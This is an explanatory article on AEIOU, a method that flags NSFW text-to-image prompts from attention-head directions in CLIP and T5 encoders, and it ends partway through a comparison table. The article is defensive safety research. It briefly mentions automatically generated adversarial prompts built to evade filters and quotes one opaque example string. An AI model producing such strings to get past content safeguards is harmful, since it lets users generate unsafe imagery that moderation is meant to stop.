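# Extracting a single concept, such as NSFW content, from a text encoder's hidden states, and how far the method generalises

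## Text encoders, hidden states and what it means to extract a concept

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX use two networks. A text encoder turns the written prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and an image generator uses those vectors to guide the picture it makes. Developers usually choose an existing encoder, such as Google's language model T5 or CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match captions with images. Some more recent generators use a general-purpose language model instead. Because the encoder processes the prompt before any picture exists, its internal activations are a natural place to look for content that the generator should not produce.

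*Detecting and Interpreting NSFW Prompts in Text-to-Image Models Through Uncovering Harmful Semantics* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes AEIOU, a method that finds a direction for NSFW ("not safe for work") content in each of the text encoder's attention heads. One version of the paper calls the method HiddenGuard. It uses these directions to flag prompts, identify the offending words and weaken the NSFW content in the picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues think the same approach could extract other concepts, but write that "this study does not explore the extraction of other concepts". So it remains open whether such a direction exists for a named person, a painter's style or an ordinary object, and whether finding it would be enough to remove that thing from a picture.

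### From prompt to picture

One prompt in Wang and colleagues' paper is "A woman stands on the beach, facing the sea." A tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompt has eleven. CLIP uses a fixed length of 77 tokens. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) explains that Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills this length with a start token, the prompt's tokens, an end token and then padding, which in this model consists of more copies of the end token. The beach prompt would need 64 padding tokens.

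Each token gets a starting vector, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the network holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Within a layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network (an MLP) reworks each token's vector by itself. Both steps add their result to what was already there. With $Z^{l}$ for all the hidden states after layer $l$:

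$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{ATT}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel. For every token, each head computes a weighted sum over the tokens it may draw on. Each head has its own weights, so different heads can gather different information. AEIOU reads the heads' outputs before the layer merges them, because merging may obscure some of the information a single head gathered.

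The encoder produces two outputs after its final layer. The pooled embedding is a single vector that summarises the whole prompt, which CLIP takes from the end token. The conditional embedding is the full set of 77 vectors, which the image generator in Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives. The generator starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, its cross-attention layers use the prompt's vectors to update every region of the image.

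Newer generators use the text encoder's output differently. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe designs that put text and image tokens into one sequence and run attention over both, and designs that also add the pooled embedding to the signal for the current noise level. The encoders have changed too, from CLIP to T5 to language models. Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders. FLUX.1 uses T5 plus one CLIP pooled embedding, and the small FLUX.2 Klein uses the language model Qwen3, according to Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. Wang and colleagues tested AEIOU on two CLIP encoders and on T5, so they have no evidence about the language-model encoders that many recent generators use.

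### Why CLIP's end token is special

Whether one token can stand for the whole prompt depends on the encoder's mask, which sets some attention weights to zero. CLIP has a causal mask, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the beach prompt, the hidden state for "woman" therefore contains nothing about the beach. Wang and colleagues pair the prompt with an unsafe twin, "A naked woman stands on the beach, facing the sea." The opening "A" has the same hidden states in both prompts at every layer, because nothing before it differs. The end token is the first position that can hold the meaning of the entire sentence, because it comes after all the words. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the copies of the end token used as padding can hold it too, because CLIP's encoder has no mask that stops them from attending to the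 prompt. CLIP's training also helps concentrate the sentence's meaning in the end token, since it compares only that token's vector with the image.

T5's encoder instead uses a "fully-visible" mask, which lets every position draw on every other, so any token may carry information about the whole sentence (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*). Wang and colleagues still read only T5's last token, for consistency, and their detector works there too. A decoder-only language model such as Qwen3 uses a causal mask, as CLIP does, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

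In generators that use CLIP, the picture depends heavily on the end token. *Padding Tone* (2025) masked everything else and measured the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. The score fell only from 0.34 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end tokens between the two prompts in each of 3,000 pairs and found that these tokens influenced the picture more than the words did, partly because padding makes them so numerous. When Kim and No zeroed out the word vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the pictures mostly kept their original composition; when they kept only the word vectors, the pictures collapsed. Their result agrees with the other two papers, although their main experiments used an unusual case, prompts for which the model reproduces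 a memorised training image.

This makes the end token a good place to find a concept. Weakening the concept in the picture is harder, because the generator also receives all the other vectors. Wang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a direction they found at the end token means the same thing at every other position.

### Concepts as directions

Wang and colleagues first plotted the pooled embeddings of more than 35,000 prompts using principal component analysis, which reduces the data to the few directions along which they vary most. The safe and unsafe prompts overlapped heavily, but the same kind of plot showed a clear boundary in some individual heads. This is a reasonable motive for looking inside the encoder, but a weaker one than it seems, because the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that best separate two groups. A trained classifier might still do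 well on the pooled embeddings.

A concept direction is a vector along which a concept gets stronger or weaker. To measure how much of the concept a hidden state $h$ contains, one projects it onto the direction $u$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\langle h, u\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the hidden state and $u$, and the denominator is the length of $u$. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the direction for nudity were (3, 4), which has length 5. If the harmless beach prompt gives (1, −2) and the version with "naked" gives (4, 2), their scores are (3 − 8)/5 = −1 and (12 + 8)/5 = 4, so a threshold at zero separates them.

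In this example the two hidden states differ by exactly (3, 4), the direction itself. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, turn this into a definition. A concept has a direction if, for every pair of inputs that differ only in that concept, the difference between their vectors is a multiple of one fixed vector. This is a demanding condition, because adding "naked" to a sentence about a beach would have to move the encoder's vector the same way as adding it to a sentence about a museum. A classifier needs much less, since a line can separate two groups of points even when the individual pairs differ in many different directions. Sonthalia and colleagues note that such separability does not guarantee a direction that can be used for manipulation.

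The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it remains unproven. Its strong form is that all the features a network uses are directions, and its weak form is that some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong form, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. It also argues that almost nothing could refute the weak form. It recommends that each claim name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data, because evidence for one feature is little evidence for another. By that standard, success with NSFW prompts in CLIP is little evidence that the method will work for other concepts or text encoders.

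Even within the same model, a concept's direction can fail to transfer from one setting to another. Sonthalia and colleagues examined 46 vision encoders, which process images rather than text, and looked for the direction that leads from "two" to "three". They always found one within a single kind of picture, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers. Between different kinds of picture, the direction transferred better than chance in only 46.9% of cases.

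How the concept is defined also matters. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish white stones from black ones in its hidden states were right 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers redefined the categories as "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. A failed search for a direction may just mean that the researcher defined the concept differently from how the network represents it.

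### Detecting, changing, and changing nothing else

"Extracting" a concept can mean detecting it in a prompt, changing it in the picture, or changing it without affecting anything else. A paper can show the first without coming close to showing the last.

Detection requires the least evidence, since the scores only have to separate harmful from harmless prompts that were not used to find the direction. The harmless prompts should also match the harmful ones in every other respect, as in the beach pair, or the detector may only be distinguishing two writing styles. Even a perfect detector shows only that the hidden states contain the information. Lee and colleagues stress the difference between a feature that can be read from a network's activations and one that the network uses to produce its output.

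Spingarn and colleagues show how wide the gap can be between the information in a text encoder's vectors and the information an image generator needs. They replaced each word's vectors with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. This kept the word's meaning and position but removed all information about the rest of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein still made pictures that a vision-language model rated on a par with the normal ones. The original vectors did contain information about how the words related to each other, but these generators could reconstruct the relations without it. If the same holds for harmful content, a harmful meaning that arises from a combination of innocent words might be easy to detect in the encoder but hard to remove there.

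This is in tension with the experiments on the end token, which matters only because it gathers context. But those experiments used older generators that rely on CLIP alone, while Spingarn and colleagues used newer ones with T5 or a language model. The location of the information that matters for the picture probably depends on the generator, so a method for changing concepts has to be tested on each one.

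To show that a direction changes a concept, researchers have to alter the activations along that direction, generate pictures and count how many still contain the concept. Comparing the results with those from a random direction of the same length also helps, since any large enough disturbance can spoil a picture.

Changing only the concept is much harder, as the two-number example shows. The obvious way to remove nudity from (4, 2) is to subtract its whole projection onto the nudity direction, 4 × (0.6, 0.8). That leaves (1.6, −1.2), with a nudity score of zero. The harmless prompt was at (1, −2), so the generator now has to make a picture from a point that neither prompt would produce. The subtraction may also unintentionally change the scores of other concepts. A concept whose direction is (4, −3), at right angles to nudity, keeps its score of 2, but one whose direction is (1, 0) drops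 from 4 to 1.6.

Something like this happened when Wang and colleagues subtracted their NSFW directions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The more they subtracted, the fewer NSFW pictures the model produced, and the match with the prompt declined only a little. But the altered embeddings moved outside the normal range, and picture quality often suffered. With the prompt "a beautiful naked woman", the composition held until they had removed about 68% of the projection, after which the picture's structure and the woman's identity changed. They present the procedure as a way to understand the encoder and say that it cannot be used directly to erase concepts. AEIOU can therefore detect a concept and alter it, but Wang and colleagues do not claim that it leaves everything else unchanged. Supporting that claim would require measuring the effect on other concepts, especially those nearest the target, such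 as other painters when one painter is removed or other people when one person is removed.

### What counts as NSFW

In ordinary use, NSFW mostly means nudity and sex, but research on image generators often uses the term much more broadly. Wang and colleagues include violent, hateful and otherwise harmful pictures. One of their main sources is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Their other sources are narrower. The 500 prompts from the message board 4chan are mostly discriminatory, the 200 in NSFW200 are sexual or bloody, and the 1,143 they sampled from the LAION-COCO dataset are mainly sexual. Wang and colleagues say that sexual prompts are the best covered and of the highest quality. A single score for "NSFW" can therefore depend more on sexual content than the definition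 suggests.

This is why "does it work beyond sexual content?" and "does it work beyond harmful content?" need different tests. Kinds of harm overlap in their vocabulary (Wang and colleagues point out that the same swear words appear in several categories), so a direction for offensive language in general could do fairly well on many of them. That overlap doesn't help with a painter's name or a breed of dog. The consequences of a mistake also differ. A filter that removes a little too much violence may be tolerable, but a method that removes one painter and damages five others has failed. AEIOU trains separate directions for the seven I2P categories but does not test concepts beyond harmful content.

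## How the NSFW direction is computed in each attention head

AEIOU uses two sets of labelled prompts, one harmless and one NSFW, and a text encoder whose weights it leaves unchanged. It runs every prompt through the encoder, records each attention head's output at the end token, and finds the direction in each head that best separates the two sets. To check a new prompt, it measures how far the prompt lies along each of these directions, averages the results and compares the average with a threshold. The method adds only some matrix arithmetic to the encoder's normal work and needs no second neural network.

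### Why the method reads the heads

Wang and colleagues chose to work with individual attention heads because the encoder's later steps mix the heads' outputs together. They argue that the encoder's final vector suits image generation but not necessarily moderation.

Wang and colleagues' plots also suggested that different heads respond to different kinds of harm. In one head, violent and hateful prompts were separate from harmless ones, while sexual prompts overlapped with the harmless ones. In another, sexual and hateful prompts were separate and violent prompts overlapped. A single summary vector could hide these differences.

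It is less clear whether it does so badly enough to matter, because Wang and colleagues don't report running the same analysis on the pooled embedding. The closest evidence is a test that used the heads of only one layer at a time. The results fit their argument in the CLIP encoders, where the middle layers were more accurate than the early and final ones, but not in T5, where the later layers were the most accurate.

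### Separating one head's contribution

An attention layer's output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each head. Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking its heads' vectors and multiplying the whole stack by one output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's vector by its own block and adding the results gives exactly the same output.

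Wang and colleagues apply this to the end token. If layer $l$ has $H$ heads and the prompt's tokens are numbered from 0 to $N$, then

$$\left[\mathrm{ATT}^{l}(Z^{l-1})\right]_{\text{end}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} c^{l,h}, \qquad c^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ coming into the layer. The attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ sets how much the end token draws on token $i$, and the matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ determines what the head takes from that token and how it writes it into the output. The vector $c^{l,h}$ is the head's entire contribution to the end token, and AEIOU uses nothing else from the head. The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every prompt yields 144 of these vectors.

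The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden states before the heads use them. This common simplification is harmless if one records the heads' actual outputs while the encoder runs.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) had already applied the same decomposition to CLIP's image encoder. It split the encoder's output by layer, head and image region. Many heads had recognisable specialities, such as counting, colours or places, and nearly all of the direct effect on the output came from the last four attention layers. Removing the heads associated with a misleading cue in a set of bird photographs raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 48% to 73%.

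AEIOU instead applies their algebra to every layer of the text encoder, and looks for a direction inside each head rather than switching whole heads off. Working inside heads seems sensible, because removing a head that responds to nudity would also remove anything else it encodes. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several.

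### Finding the direction

For each head, AEIOU now has a cloud of vectors from harmless prompts and another from NSFW prompts. Call their means $\mu_b$ and $\mu_m$. A good direction should put the two means far apart when one projects the clouds onto it, and it should also keep each cloud narrow, because distant means are of little use if the clouds are so wide that they overlap anyway. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the best compromise:

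$$u = S_w^{-1}(\mu_m - \mu_b)$$

The within-group scatter $S_w$ measures how much the vectors spread around their own group's mean. Multiplying the difference by $S_w^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of it that lie along noisy directions.

Suppose a head's output had only two numbers. The harmless mean is (1, 0), the NSFW mean is (2, 1), and the scatter is 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second:

$$S_w = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu_m - \mu_b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

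The means differ by the same amount in both coordinates, but LDA gives the first coordinate only a quarter of the weight because prompts vary so much along it for reasons unrelated to NSFW content.

A prompt's score in this head is its projection onto $u$, computed with the formula from the previous section. For a new prompt at (1.8, 0.9), the sum of products is 0.25 × 1.8 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.35. Dividing this by the length of $u$, about 1.03, gives a score of about 1.31. The point halfway between the two means scores 0.85, so the new prompt falls on the NSFW side.

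The definition of $S_w$ that Wang and colleagues print would give a different answer. Both the original version of their paper and the revision of October 2026 define it as

$$S_w = \sum_{k} \lVert c_{m_k} - \mu_m \rVert^2 + \sum_{k} \lVert c_{b_k} - \mu_b \rVert^2$$

where $c_{m_k}$ and $c_{b_k}$ are the vectors of the individual NSFW and harmless prompts. Each term is a squared length, so the total is a single number. In the example it would be 4 + 1 = 5, and dividing the difference of the means by 5 gives (0.2, 0.2), which points the same way as (1, 1). The noisy coordinate now counts as much as the clean one, and the method has become a simple difference of means. Standard LDA multiplies each deviation by its own transpose, which produces a matrix:

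$$S_w = \sum_{k} (c_{m_k} - \mu_m)(c_{m_k} - \mu_m)^{\top} + \sum_{k} (c_{b_k} - \mu_b)(c_{b_k} - \mu_b)^{\top}$$

The table compares the two directions on the same points, including a harmless prompt at (3, 0) that is unusual only in the noisy coordinate.

| Point | Score with standard LDA, direction (0.25, 1) | Score with the difference of means, direction (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mean (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.71 |
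| Halfway point (1.5, 0.5) | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| NSFW mean (2, 1) | 1.46 | 2.12 |
| New prompt (1.8, 0.9) | 1.31 | 1.91 |
| Unusual harmless prompt (3, 0) | 0.73 | 2.12 |

With a cut-off at the halfway point, standard LDA classifies the unusual harmless prompt as harmless, while the difference of means classifies it as NSFW. If both clouds were bell-shaped, with variances of 4 and 1, standard LDA would misclassify about 29% of prompts in this head and the difference of means about 33%. In a real encoder, the gap could be much larger or close to zero, depending on how uneven the spread is.

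The printed formula probably contains a notation error. Wang and colleagues name LDA as their method and separately state that they want to minimise the variance of each group along $u$, which the printed formula would not do. Anyone who programs the detector from the formula alone will build a different detector from the one they describe.

### When the scatter matrix has no inverse

Using a proper matrix creates a problem because $S_w$ has no inverse here. A head works in a small part of the encoder's vector space, often 64 or 128 dimensions according to Elhage and colleagues. In Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, the hidden states have 768 dimensions and each head can write to only 64 of them. The head's output doesn't vary in the other 704, however many prompts one collects, and a matrix with zero variance in some dimensions can't be inverted.

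The matrix is usually repaired in one of two ways. *Quantized Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019) regularises it by adding a very small positive number to every diagonal entry. (*Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, by Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), proves that Fisher discriminant analysis and LDA are equivalent.) *Face Recognition Based on Polar Frequency Features* uses a pseudo-inverse, which acts as an ordinary inverse in directions where the data vary and maps the others to zero. The choice makes almost no difference for the 704 empty dimensions, because neither group's mean has moved in them and so there is no difference between the means to amplify or discard.

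The choice between using a pseudo-inverse of $S_w$ and adding a tiny number to its diagonal before inverting matters when there are few prompts. Wang and colleagues trained one version of the detector on only ten, half of them harmless. Five points vary around their mean in at most four directions, so the two groups together give $S_w$ at most eight directions of variation in the head's 64-dimensional space. There is generally also a direction along which all five NSFW prompts have the same score and all five harmless ones share a different score. This direction separates the training prompts perfectly, perhaps by accident. The pseudo-inverse gives it no weight, while adding a tiny number to the diagonal gives it almost all the weight.

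Qu and Pei (2026), in *Structure and Regularization of Fused Objectives in Kernel Discriminant Analysis*, study a more general form of the method. They find that, with fewer samples than dimensions, all the information separating the groups lies in directions where the within-group scatter is zero. The repair is therefore important for small training sets. Wang and colleagues' derivation includes neither repair, so their formulas don't determine what the ten-prompt detector computes.

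### From 144 scores to one decision

AEIOU gives every head an equal vote. With $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the score of a prompt $p$ is

$$\mathrm{Score}(p) = \frac{1}{L H}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\langle c_p^{l,h}, u^{l,h}\rangle}{\lVert u^{l,h}\rVert}$$

Averaging many weak detectors can produce a strong one. The head in the example misclassifies about 29% of prompts, but averaging nine such heads would reduce this to about 5% if their errors were independent. Real heads process the same prompt and build on the same earlier layers, so their errors must overlap and averaging will help less.

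Weighting the heads equally also doesn't give them equal influence. Each score is divided by the length of $u$, so it still scales with the head's output. If a second head's vectors were all ten times as long as those in the example, it would separate the prompts no better, but its scores would be ten times as large and it would have ten times the influence on the average. A head with large outputs and poor separation could therefore outweigh a more accurate head with smaller outputs. Dividing each head's score by its typical spread would prevent this. A small classifier could go further by learning a weight for each head, but it would need more labelled prompts.

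The next step is to choose the threshold. The formulas don't guarantee that zero separates NSFW prompts from harmless ones, although Wang and colleagues write that in theory a prompt is NSFW if its score is above zero and harmless if it is below. In the example, the harmless mean scores 0.24, so a threshold of zero would flag a typical harmless prompt.

Zero works as the threshold only if the data are suitably centred. Subtracting the halfway point (1.5, 0.5) from every vector moves the harmless mean's score to −0.61, the NSFW mean's to +0.61 and the new prompt's to +0.46, so zero is halfway between the two means. Subtracting the average of all the training prompts' vectors generally wouldn't put zero there. If three quarters of the prompts were harmless, that average would be (1.25, 0.25), and zero would correspond to an original score of 0.55 instead of 0.85. The encoder's bias terms, constants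 that a layer adds to its output whatever the prompt, can also shift every score in a head by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues report that a threshold of zero gives high accuracy and that the best threshold differs from it by only 1% to 3%, though they don't define what the percentage is relative to. They attribute the difference, tentatively, to training prompts that don't fully represent NSFW prompts in general. Their code may also centre the data in a way the formulas omit, or the offsets of many heads may roughly cancel. A shift in any head hardly matters for detection, because it moves every prompt's average by the same amount, and a threshold learned from data accounts for it.

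The threshold they actually use is the one with the highest F1 score on the training set. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are NSFW, with recall, the share of NSFW prompts that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The choice of threshold depends on how common NSFW prompts are. Suppose a threshold flags 90 of 100 NSFW prompts and 10 harmless ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. With the same harmless prompts but only 10 NSFW ones, the detector would catch 9 and still flag 10 harmless prompts, so precision would fall to 0.47 and F1 to 0.62. A stricter threshold might then do better. Wang and colleagues drew their 2,000 training prompts at random from a collection in which about seven in ten were harmless. A service where NSFW requests are rare should probably reset the threshold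 using its own traffic.

The same calculation can be adapted in two ways. To distinguish kinds of harm, one can compute a direction for each category and use the highest category score as the overall score. To correct missed detections, one can collect prompts that got past the detector and give them extra weight in the NSFW mean and the scatter. Ten such prompts among 1,000 would normally contribute 1% of the mean. If each is counted twenty times, they contribute about 17%, so these few prompts can rotate the direction noticeably.

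### Tracing the score back to words

A user whose prompt the system blocks will want to know which words caused it. AEIOU first compares the head's output at each position with the NSFW direction, this time using cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\hat{E}_i = \frac{\langle c_i, u\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

Attention has already mixed the tokens, so the similarity at a position does not yet show which tokens are responsible for it. In "a naked woman", the output at "woman" contains information from "naked" and may look just as NSFW. Wang and colleagues therefore use the attention weights to pass each position's similarity back to the tokens it came from.

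Suppose there are only two words, "naked" and "woman", and both positions have a similarity of 0.5. Because of CLIP's causal mask, "naked" can attend only to itself. Suppose "woman" gives 60% of its attention to "naked" and 40% to itself. Passing the similarities back in proportion to attention gives "naked" 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 and "woman" 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This attributes most of the similarity to "naked", which is the kind of answer a user needs.

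The printed formula for the first layer doesn't do this. It reads

$$E_i = \sum_{j=0}^{N} \alpha_{j,i}\,\hat{E}_i$$

where $\alpha_{j,i}$ is the attention weight from token $j$ to position $i$. The similarity $\hat{E}_i$ is the same in every term, and the attention weights of a position add up to 1, as Gandelsman and colleagues note in their version of the decomposition. The sum is therefore just $\hat{E}_i$ again, and both words keep their 0.5. To get 0.8 and 0.2, one has to add over the receiving positions instead:

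$$E_j = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_{j,i}\,\hat{E}_i$$

Wang and colleagues almost certainly intended this. Their formula for deeper layers sums over $j$ in the first version of the paper and over $i$ in the October 2026 revision, although the label on the left-hand side is still $i$.

Deeper layers are harder because their input vectors are already mixtures. AEIOU multiplies the attention maps of successive layers to estimate how much of each original token has reached a given position, then averages the results over all heads and layers. Wang and colleagues call this an approximation, and it is rough because the formula multiplies the map of head 3 in one layer by the map of head 3 in the next, even though head numbering is arbitrary and each head receives the combined output of all the earlier ones. The product also leaves out the residual connections, which carry a token's own vector forward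 without attention, so a word probably influences its own position more than the product indicates.

Credit is also biased towards the start of the prompt, because an early word can receive it from every later position, but the last word can receive it only from itself and the end tokens.

For a single layer, an exact alternative to the cosine-based values is to split the head's score into one term per token. The head's output at the end token is a sum over tokens, so its score is too, and each term $\alpha_i \langle W_{VO} z_i, u\rangle / \lVert u\rVert$ measures what one position contributed. Gandelsman and colleagues use the same kind of sum to highlight the parts of an image that contribute to a given direction. This would not undo the mixing in earlier layers, but the terms would add up to the score that AEIOU uses for its decision. The cosine-based values don't add up to that score,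 so they are better for finding suspicious words than for explaining the decision.

They may still be useful as a guide. Wang and colleagues report that the method picks out the sensitive words in ordinary prompts and the relevant fragments in adversarial ones. Attackers generate adversarial prompts automatically to evade filters, and these prompts can contain opaque strings such as "vigorconseshrisensuoutgoing".

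### Subtracting the direction

The second additional use is to weaken the NSFW content and watch the picture change. For every head and every token $i$, AEIOU removes a fraction $\beta$ of the projection onto the NSFW direction:

$$\hat{c}_i^{\,l,h} = c_i^{\,l,h} - \beta\,\mathrm{Score}(p_i)^{l,h}\,\frac{u^{l,h}}{\lVert u^{l,h}\rVert}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the head's output unchanged, and setting $\beta = 1$ removes its entire component along $u$. The encoder then recomputes its hidden states from the altered outputs and produces a new conditional embedding for the image generator.

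Centring did not hurt detection, but it matters here. With $\beta = 1$, the prompt at (1.8, 0.9) moves to about (1.48, −0.37), where its score is zero. A typical harmless prompt in that head scores 0.24, and removing about 81% of the projection would have been enough to match that. The same subtraction would also move the harmless mean from (1, 0) to about (0.94, −0.24), although that mean contains no NSFW content to remove.

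The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for removing it. In the example, NSFW content moves the average vector by (1, 1), but LDA chooses the direction (0.25, 1) because the first coordinate is noisy. Starting at the NSFW mean, (2, 1), and subtracting along the LDA direction until the score matches the harmless mean's 0.24 gives about (1.71, −0.18). This leaves most of the shift in the first coordinate and pushes the second below its harmless value. Subtracting (1, 1) instead gives exactly the harmless mean, (1, 0). In this example, the difference of means, which the misprinted formula would produce, is therefore worse for detection but better for editing. The same conflict should arise in any head where the spread is uneven, which is a good reason to test both directions for each purpose.

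Even at $\beta = 1$, the subtraction can leave NSFW content in the conditional embedding, because it alters only what the heads add. The word "naked" enters the encoder with its own starting vector, and the residual connections carry that vector forward. Elhage and colleagues observe that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. The MLPs can also add more information. With the prompt "a man with blood all over his face", some dirty marks remained at $\beta = 1$.

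Finally, AEIOU assumes that every token shares the feature space of the end token, where it learned $u$. This is partly safe, because a head uses the same matrix $W_{VO}$ at every position, so all its outputs lie in the same small subspace. But within that subspace, the direction of NSFW content and the average for harmless words may still differ between positions. If harmless nouns in the example head clustered around (3, 1), they would score about 1.70, more than the NSFW mean at the end token, and the method would make large changes to ordinary words. One could test the assumption by learning a direction at several other positions, measuring the angle between each direction and $u$, and comparing the average scores of harmless words across positions.

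### What a new concept would require

The labelled prompts are the only part of AEIOU specific to NSFW content. The decomposition, LDA formula, averaging, attribution and subtraction would be the same for other concepts, such as a dog or Van Gogh. Each new concept would require a set of prompts that contain it and a set that do not, new means, scatters and directions for every head, and a new threshold. A different text encoder would also need its own directions because its heads are different.

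The labels and the contrast between the two sets therefore define the concept. AEIOU's harmless prompts are plain captions of everyday photographs, while one prompt in its hate category is "ghost as an emoji, telegram sticker design, flat design, glossy design, white outline". LDA uses any difference that helps separate the two sets, whether or not it relates to NSFW content, so part of the direction could reflect how people write requests for stickers and digital art.

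The problem would be worse for Van Gogh's style. Comparing prompts that name Van Gogh with photograph captions would yield a direction for paintings in general, mixed with whatever is particular to Van Gogh. It would be better to keep each sentence fixed and swap in the names of other painters, especially similar ones. Even then, the heads might respond only to the name. Testing whether the direction represents the style would require held-out prompts that refer to it indirectly, for example by describing a famous painting, to see whether they also score highly. Removing the style would also require test prompts for similar painters and ordinary subjects.

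## How accurately the direction detects unsafe prompts

AEIOU makes almost no mistakes in its developers' tests. Wang and colleagues assembled more than 35,000 prompts, trained the detector on 2,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The harmless prompts were 25,008 captions from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. The NSFW prompts came from I2P, the smaller sources described earlier, and attack software.

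One measure of a detector's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random NSFW prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AEIOU's AUC was 0.999 on CLIP-L, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.999 on the larger CLIP-G and 0.998 on T5. At the chosen threshold, the CLIP-L version caught 98.3% of NSFW prompts and wrongly flagged 0.85% of harmless ones. The best of the eight competing detectors, GuardT2I, had an AUC of 0.916. It uses a language model to turn the encoder's output back into readable text. AEIOU was also the fastest, taking 0.64 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 9 for the quickest competitor.

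The method needs very few examples. Accuracy was 95.8% with ten training prompts and 98.9% with 500, and increasing the number to 1,000 made no difference. The method doesn't need every head either, since many single layers were accurate on their own. The difference between the two sets of prompts is therefore large and appears in many parts of the encoder.

Wang and colleagues split the prompts at random, so the training and test prompts came from the same collections. To check whether the directions work on unfamiliar NSFW prompts, they left all the attack-generated ones out of the training set, and the detector still caught 98.3% of NSFW prompts overall. They ran no similar check for harmless prompts, which were all COCO captions in both sets.

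### Checks on what the direction represents

Wang and colleagues also used images to test whether the directions represent NSFW content, since high accuracy alone doesn't show this. They generated an image from each of 100 explicit prompts in NSFW200, and 87 of the images were NSFW. When they deleted the words that AEIOU's attribution method had identified and generated the images again, only 5 were NSFW.

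The method finds words that matter, but in explicit prompts those words are easy to find, and a list of banned words might have done as well. Wang and colleagues compared deleting the words AEIOU selects with deleting random words and deleting the words most similar to "NSFW" according to CLIP. But they measured how fast AEIOU's own score fell, which favours the words AEIOU ranks highest. Counting NSFW images after each kind of deletion would have been a fairer test.

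Subtracting the direction gives more direct evidence, because the prompt stays the same. As Wang and colleagues removed more of the NSFW projection from "a beautiful naked woman", the woman in the picture turned away and covered herself with her hands, until only the part above her shoulders was visible. The blood in "a man with blood all over his face" changed colour until it looked like oil stains, then faded. But subtraction also damages the pictures, which rules it out as an erasure method. They report no comparison with a random direction of the same length, so this damage could account for some of the drop in NSFW images across the 100 prompts.

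The gradual changes are hard to explain as damage alone, which suggests that the directions encode nudity and blood. They may also encode other things, since subtracting a direction that mixes nudity with other concepts would still remove nudity.

### A second test with much lower scores

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) uses the CLIP-L version of AEIOU as a baseline for its own detector, Wukong. AEIOU's AUC was 0.68 on I2P, 0.72 on CoPro and 0.74 on Wukong-demons, a new dataset. In CoPro, a language model wrote the unsafe prompts around harmful concepts, and each safe prompt is an unsafe one with the offending terms replaced.

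Both papers also include three of the other detectors: OpenAI's moderation model, an open-source NSFW text classifier trained on Reddit posts, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's embedding with those of harmful concept words.

| Detector | AUC in Wang and colleagues' test | Wukong-demons | I2P | CoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
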